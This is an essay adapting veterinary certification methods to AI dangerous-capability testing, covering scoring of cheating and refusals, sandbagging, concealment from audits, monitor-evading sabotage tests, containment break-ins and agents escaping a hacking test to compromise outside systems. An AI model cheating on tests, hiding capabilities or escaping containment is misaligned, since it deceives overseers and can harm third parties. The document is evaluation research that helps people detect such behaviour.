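AI developers can keep most of the veterinary certification tools, but they have to change nearly all of them. Each tool depends on an assumption about the thing tested, which can be false for AI models because of concealment, abilities added later, or a lack of comparable models.

### Deciding what counts as a positive

A case definition depends on people agreeing on whether a given result is positive. With AI models they often disagree, because a model can reach the right answer by a forbidden method or refuse to answer.

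In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

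| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have needed them under either of the other two rules but not under METR's standard one. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it relied on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which in Bayesian terms served as the prior.

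Whether a test should count cheating as success depends on the capability being tested. Stealing the answer to a programming task doesn't show that a model can program, but it is evidence that the model can hack. OpenAI describes a case from ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, in which GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw and used it to run its own code on the target. OpenAI warns that prior exposure to old flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score. In ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, a judge checks that the model used the intended flaw, so using a different one would count as a failure.

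Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. In some biological tests of Astra, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, left refused questions out of its scores. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 80% by OpenAI's rule and 75% by SecureBio's. Counting refusals as failures would give 60%. OpenAI's rule is the safest of the three for claiming that a capability is absent, since the model might have answered the refused questions correctly. But it makes trends harder to interpret. Astra refused more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to the additional refusals.

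Developers also need a rule for scores that look too low. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate molecules would bind to a protein. Only one did, so a random pick would be right 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0.0%. The explanation may be innocent. Astra was not told how many candidates were correct, so it may have lost points by naming several or none. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out that only one was correct from a variable name containing "single_true".

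Case definition therefore still works for AI models, provided the developer decides in advance how to count refusals, cheating and broken tools. A cautious developer could count every ambiguous run as a success. If the total is still below the threshold, the developer can claim that the capability is absent. Otherwise, it can examine the ambiguous runs one by one, as a veterinarian follows up a positive blood sample. Sol would have failed the initial count, which seems right given how little METR trusted its own estimates.

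The developer should also name the version of the definition it used. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it could be clearer.

### Measuring a test on known positives

A laboratory that measures a test's sensitivity on animals known to be infected assumes that they resemble the infected animals it has yet to find. A developer makes the same kind of assumption when it tries its tests on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to have a dangerous capability. It should try the full testing programme on these models, including the step where staff interpret the results, because people can misread the results of a good test.

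Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, describes several exercises of this kind. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to sabotage its users, including Anthropic, in ways that lead to catastrophe. In one exercise, an automated auditing tool examined versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with system prompts instructing them to behave oddly, and identified the odd behaviour in seven cases out of ten. The most relevant of the three misses was a model that quietly did poor research, a form of sandbagging that an auditor could mistake for ordinary weakness.

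Other exercises went better. Anthropic trained four models to be subtly misaligned, and the auditing tool rated all four as worse than their ordinary counterparts. A person working with an automated auditor also caught all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two benign ones, but Anthropic had not trained the three saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

Seven out of ten is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. In the earlier example, where half of all models have the capability and 10% of those conceal it, a model that passes still has a 9.1% probability of having the capability, even if the tests are perfect on all other models. An audit that catches 70% of concealing models lowers this probability to 2.9%. It would be 6.1% if the audit caught 35% of them, and 0.7% if it caught 93%.

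More model organisms would narrow the range. To show with 95% confidence that its programme catches more than 90% of concealing models, a developer would have to test 29 and catch them all, since a programme that catches 90% would catch all 29 only about 4.7% of the time. The 29 also have to be made in different ways, because testing models made with the same password-locking recipe would only measure the programme's ability to detect that recipe. Similarly, a Swedish laboratory that checked its chlamydia test on ordinary strains before 2006 would have found excellent sensitivity but learned nothing about the variant that the test missed.

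Testing with known positives still works if developers report the test's sensitivity separately for each kind of concealment and do not assume it holds for kinds they have not built. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated all of its exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

### When a second test adds nothing

Veterinarians combine slaughterhouse inspections with blood samples because an infection that escapes one may not escape the other. The gain depends on how often both fail in the same cases. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity Se, and their failures have correlation ρ. The probability that both miss a capability that is present is:

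P(both miss) = (1 − Se)² + ρ × Se × (1 − Se)

The table gives the results for two tests with a sensitivity of 80% and a prior probability of 50%.

| Relation between the failures | Probability that both miss | Combined sensitivity | Probability of the capability after two clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4% | 96% | 3.8% |
| Partly dependent (ρ = 0.5) | 12% | 88% | 10.7% |
| Fully dependent (ρ = 1) | 20% | 80% | 16.7% |

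If two tests are fully dependent, the second misses exactly the cases the first missed, so the developer gains nothing by running it.

AI tests can look very different and still fail for the same reason. A model that hides its knowledge of virology will do badly on both a virology quiz and a two-day trial with human experts. It is better to combine the quiz with training the model on correct demonstrations, because that method depends less on the model's cooperation. It fails for other reasons, such as the lack of any demonstration for a novel weapon.

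Tests can also share a flaw in the tools used to run or grade them. If a developer runs every test with the same poor harness, all the tests may underestimate the model. Anthropic used other Claude models to grade and monitor Opus 4.6, so a fault the graders share could affect many results. Its researchers therefore spent tens of hours reading transcripts and did not find many important misses. But they read only a handful from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing.

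A developer can estimate how dependent two tests are by running both on the same model organisms. If each test misses 10 of 50 models, independent tests would both miss about two of the same models. If both miss the same eight, the developer should treat them as nearly one test. Combining tests still works if the developer accounts for this dependence, but the estimate again covers only the kinds of concealment in the 50 models.

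### Choosing where to look and how much to spend

Risk-based sampling depends on experts knowing where a problem is most likely to be. Suppose a capability would show in 1% of all tasks, and experts think that one-fifth of the tasks are four times as likely as the others to reveal it. If they are right, the rate in that fifth is 2.5%, and a developer needs 119 tasks from it for a surveillance sensitivity of 95%, compared with 299 drawn from all tasks. But if the selected tasks are no more likely than the others to reveal it, 119 tasks give a sensitivity of only 70%.

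There are few confirmed cases on which to base such factors, so the tool works only if the developer spends part of its budget on tasks that its experts did not favour. The developer should also spread its effort across more than one level of difficulty. In simulations, Bova and colleagues found that testers do best when they divide their investment between tests close to the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. This lets them track the frontier steadily and limits how late they notice a jump.

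Estimating the expected cost of error can help an authority decide how much testing is enough. The *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* adds the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of missing an infection, and treats the programme with the lowest total as economically best. Researchers have used this approach in Denmark to compare two ways of inspecting pork for bovine tuberculosis.

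For automated AI tests, more testing is nearly always worth the cost. In the earlier example with a prior of 50%, going from 299 failed trials to 458 lowers the probability of a missed capability from 4.8% to 1%. At about $10 an attempt, the average in AISI's hacking tests, the extra 159 trials cost $1,590. If the model is not concealing anything, they are worth running whenever a mistaken clearance would cost more than about $42,000.

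The method is much less useful for deciding when to stop testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for novel weapons in terms of events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. When the possible loss is that large, almost any affordable test is worth running, so the calculation can't be used to tell a reasonable testing programme from an excessive one.

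A missed capability would also mostly harm the public, while the developer pays for the safeguards if it finds one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports the resulting incentive problem as one justification for the policy's revision in February 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Farmers have a similar incentive when reporting an infection would mean losing the herd. Expected cost of error therefore still works for choosing between tests, but somebody other than the developer needs to set the cost of a miss.

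### Expiry dates

Whoever sets an expiry date assumes somebody can estimate how quickly the risk builds up after a test, whether from new infections in a country or new tools for a model.

An expiry date on a certificate is still useful for AI models because it forces a new test. Suppose a clean test leaves a 4.8% probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer will accept up to 10%. If there is a 1% chance each month that a new tool adds the capability, the probability reaches 9.4% after five months and 10.3% after six, so the certificate should last five months. With a 3% chance, it should last only one. Nobody knows which monthly figure is closer to the truth, so the choice of date is a judgement, as it is with safety margins.

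Even regular tests notice a dangerous model late. In the model by Bova and colleagues, with a constant detection rate r, the probability that testers have noticed an AI system that is a distance x past a threshold is:

1 − e^(−rx)

The chance that testers notice a system has crossed the danger threshold is zero at the moment of crossing. If one unit is 1/r, roughly the average amount by which tests underestimate the danger, the chance is 63% when the system is one unit past the threshold and 95% when it is three units past. A developer that wants a 95% chance of warning by the time a system becomes dangerous should set its alarm three units below the threshold. This requires knowing r, which the developer can only estimate from known positives.

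### What should trigger a new test

A country does not wait for its next survey if cattle next door fall ill. Developers can also write down events that would end a certificate early. In February, Anthropic listed each claim that its case for Opus 4.6 depended on, with an example of what would cast doubt on it. The examples include:

- Further training: Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely. Small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation are exempt if Anthropic has good reason to expect no important change.
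- Scale: a new model goes through at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, or gains as much from its initial training as five times the computation would give.
- Skill at sabotage: a model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena. Opus 4.6 scored 18% when a monitor could read its reasoning and 16% when it could not reason before acting.
- Falling scores: a model's measured ability at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then declines without a harmless explanation. Anthropic says this would probably lead it to investigate sandbagging.

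The last trigger is a good idea that few veterinary programmes could copy, because nobody has a record of how an infection tested while it was developing. But it does not specify how large a decline must be. During training, Opus 4.6 showed modest, unexplained declines on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not believe that sandbagging was the cause, but outsiders cannot tell how large a decline would have changed that view.

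Some of the numerical thresholds it does give are lenient. For example, another trigger is a new method that more than halves the failure rate on a sabotage test. Opus 4.6 failed 82% of the time on SHADE-Arena with monitored reasoning, so the method would have to raise its success rate from 18% to above 59%. A method that raised it to 50% would nearly triple the model's success rate without setting off this trigger.

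Anthropic's general policy, revised in July 2026, sets capability thresholds, but the company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR was still using as its reference in June 2026, calls for a new assessment after a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as allowing users to fine-tune it. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart note that such schedules rely on a wide enough gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability.

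Google DeepMind's original schedule is tied to training, so a better harness for an unchanged model would not trigger new tests. OpenAI's rule covers changes that OpenAI makes itself. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Of the three companies' triggers, only Anthropic's clearly covers a method invented by someone outside the company, and it applies only to sabotage tests.

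Anthropic's results show that whether a model exceeds a capability threshold can depend on the test setup. On a test of how much a model can speed up a piece of software, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold improvement with a new scaffold, well past the threshold of 300. This was more than double its result with the standard setup, so a certificate based on the standard setup would have put the model below the threshold.

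A developer also needs to know when it can keep relying on an old finding. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended an earlier low-risk finding to the new model because it saw no risk-critical changes to what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. These conditions are sensible, but they would all still hold if someone else built a new harness for the model. Retest triggers therefore still work for AI models if the list also includes events outside the developer's control.

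### Restricting access

A veterinary authority can certify a region as free of an infection that circulates elsewhere if fences, inspections and movement permits keep it out. The equivalent for AI is to control who can use a model and which tools it can reach. The developer then only has to show that the wrong people can't use a dangerous capability, even if the model has it.

OpenAI has done this with Astra, without claiming that the model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The model refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. A persistent attacker who made 20 such requests, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore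 also relies on filters and on monitoring that can link separate conversations.

Unlike a fence for cattle, containment for an AI model has to withstand a model that can study it. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, measures whether a model can break into software resembling parts of the company's own containment systems. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets, and Sol into one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software alone, because further layers surround it. But agents had already broken out of an OpenAI hacking test in July and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, encrypting copies of the model and monitoring every task in which Astra uses tools.

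Protected zones still work for a model kept on its developer's servers, provided the developer tests the barriers against the model itself as well as against outsiders. They don't work once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer control where copies go.

### The verdicts

The table includes tools that earlier sections assessed.

| Veterinary tool | Assumption | Main threat | Verdict for AI models |
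|---|---|---|---|
| Case definition | People agree on what is positive | Cheating, refusals and partial success | Survives, with rules for ambiguous results |
| Design prevalence and sample size | Testers can sample from a known population | No register of dangerous tasks | Survives if changed: a success rate on a stated set of tasks |
| Sensitivity from known positives | Known cases resemble unknown ones | Concealment of a kind nobody has built | Survives if changed: one estimate for each kind |
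| Confirmatory testing | A better test can settle a doubtful result | No such test for concealment | Survives for a high score, fails for suspected sandbagging |
| Combining tests | Tests fail in different cases | Concealment can defeat several tests at once | Survives if changed: developers must measure the dependence |
| Risk-based sampling | Experts know where the risk is | Few past cases | Survives if changed: some tasks chosen at random |
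| Prior probability | Similar cases give a starting point | No population of comparable models | Survives if changed: a stated range or worst case |
| Expected cost of error | Somebody can price a mistake | Extreme losses that fall on others | Survives if changed: only for choosing between tests |
| Quarantine period | Hidden infections show within a known time | New tools have no incubation period | Fails |
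| Expiry date | Risk builds up at a rate that experts can estimate | No record of how often tools add a capability | Survives if changed: a deadline set by judgement |
| Retest triggers | Authorities hear of relevant changes | Private tools and hidden abilities | Survives if changed: includes outside events |
| Protected zone | The authority controls the border | Stolen or public weights, and escape by the model | Survives on the developer's servers, fails for public weights |

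Only case definition works for AI models in nearly its original form. The other tools need a number that AI developers lack or an assumption that they cannot fully check, so a certificate has to state the number and the assumption it relies on.

### Safety cases built on inability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long stated their assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The simplest kind for an AI model is an inability argument, which is that the model cannot cause the harm, whatever it or its users want. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* accepts that a safety case against sabotage may at first rely heavily on the limits of a model's abilities. As those limits disappear, the developer has to add evidence about monitoring, internal restrictions and the model's tendencies.

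Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises that such cases often rely on. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. This may not hold if the model hides the capability during testing or gains it later through new tools. The second is that weaker, precursor abilities will appear before dangerous ones, giving testers a warning. This could fail if a single improvement in training produced both at once.

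Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 combines inability with other evidence. It makes four claims:

- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- An audit of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an audit.
- The model is too weak at long plans and at reasoning without visible text to do great damage under Anthropic's safeguards.

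All four matter to the conclusion, and sandbagging could undermine the last two, since both depend on low scores. Anthropic gives two answers to this. For mathematics and software, it points out that it trained the model to do well on tasks like those in the tests, so the model probably could not hold back on them. This is a fairly strong argument. A model could in principle resist training by never trying the actions that earn a reward, but then it would be unlikely to become as good at programming as Opus 4.6.

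Anthropic did not train the model for sabotage tests, and it admits that sandbagging is harder to rule out on those tests. It considers sandbagging unlikely mainly because its training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. This argument is partly circular, because Anthropic uses the low score on SHADE-Arena as evidence that the model could not hide a dangerous goal, but trusts that score partly because it thinks the model has no such goal.

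Some other evidence does not depend on this circular reasoning. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and accidentally deleted files, often in work Anthropic had trained it hard to do well. A model that makes such mistakes would probably also slip up while hiding a goal across thousands of monitored tasks. But a model that makes mistakes in a long programming job might still be able to deliberately do badly on a short test.

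The elicitation for the sabotage tests was also limited. Anthropic tried several prompts on SHADE-Arena but did not fine-tune the model for the task. A second test measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. Anthropic thought its elicitation on this test was so poor that it had no confidence in the result. It disclosed this in the report, so readers can see that the claim about hiding rests on less evidence than the claim about software.

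### Does stating an assumption make it safer?

A critic could object that stating assumptions does not reduce the danger. If a developer writes "we assume that no more than 5% of capable models conceal their ability", the figure is no better founded for being written down. A long list of assumptions may even make a weak case look rigorous. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify their assumptions as well as state them, and they argue that some cannot be justified with current methods. For example, no test can show that testers have thought of every way a model could be dangerous.

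The objection is correct, but stating an assumption lets other people challenge it. An outside researcher who sees the 5% figure can build a model organism that evades the audit, or show that the conclusion no longer holds at 10%. A developer can also attach a trigger to the assumption, as Anthropic did. Veterinarians open their assumptions to similar challenges when they publish the probability of disease introduction they used.

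This reply is weakest for concealment, because a model that conceals well may never set off a trigger. METR was reassured that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

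A fair rule would give untested assumptions no credit in the calculation. If a developer has never tried its audit on models that conceal their capabilities, it should set d, the chance of catching such a model, to zero. The developer may still find the remaining risk acceptable, but readers can then see how much of the confidence comes from evidence.

### A sample certificate

The certificate below is for Heron 2, an invented model from an invented developer, and all its figures are illustrative. It covers a hacking task because a computer can generate many versions of such a task and check the results.

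| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron 2 succeeds at the task below in less than 1% of attempts |
| Task | Starting from one ordinary user account, take control of a simulated company network of 30 computers without human help |
| Population of tasks | 10,000 networks from a published generator; the claim does not extend to real networks |
| Success threshold | 1%. The developer considers 10% dangerous, which leaves a tenfold margin for better tools |
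| Scoring | Refusals, cheating and unresolved runs count as successes |
| Result | No successes in 458 attempts, each on a different network chosen at random |
| Tools | Command line, standard hacking software and the better of two harnesses, one from outside the company |
| Computation budget | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | Helpful-only version, fine-tuned on 50 worked solutions for smaller networks |
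| Sensitivity without concealment | 99% at the 1% threshold |
| Prior probability of the capability | 20%, from results for two earlier models and a panel of outside experts |
| Assumed limit on concealment | At most 5% of capable models conceal the ability |
| Detection of concealment | The full programme caught 27 of 30 model organisms, of five kinds; the calculation uses 50% because a model with its own goals may differ |
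| Probability of the capability | 0.9% on the day of issue |
| Access | The weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Issue and expiry | October 1, 2026 to March 31, 2027 |
| Assumed effect of new tools | A 1% chance each month that a tool raises the success rate to 1% or more |
| Retest triggers | Further fine-tuning beyond a small patch; a new product or harness; a public tool that doubles the score on a related test; a halving of token prices; an unexplained fall in scores during training; a model organism that evades the audit; one confirmed success by a user |
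| Action after a trigger | The developer blocks advanced hacking requests until it has repeated the test |
| Tester | An outside laboratory that may publish its conclusions without the developer's approval |

The 0.9% comes from using Bayes' theorem to combine the 20% prior with the chance that the tests miss a capable model. That chance is 3.45% under the earlier formula, assuming 5% concealment, a 50% chance of catching it and 99% sensitivity.

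The last entry is stricter than current practice. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's review and approval of METR's post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

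A reader who disagrees with an entry can change it and recalculate. If the audit could not catch any concealing model, the probability on the day of issue would be 1.5%. If, in addition, 20% of capable models concealed the ability, it would be 4.9%. With the original figures for concealment but a prior of 50%, it would be 3.3%.

The assumption about new tools matters more than any of these by the time the certificate expires. If new tools have a 1% chance per month of giving Heron 2 the capability, the probability that it has the capability rises to 6.7% after six months. At 3% per month, the probability rises to 17%, and the developer would have to choose a much earlier expiry date.
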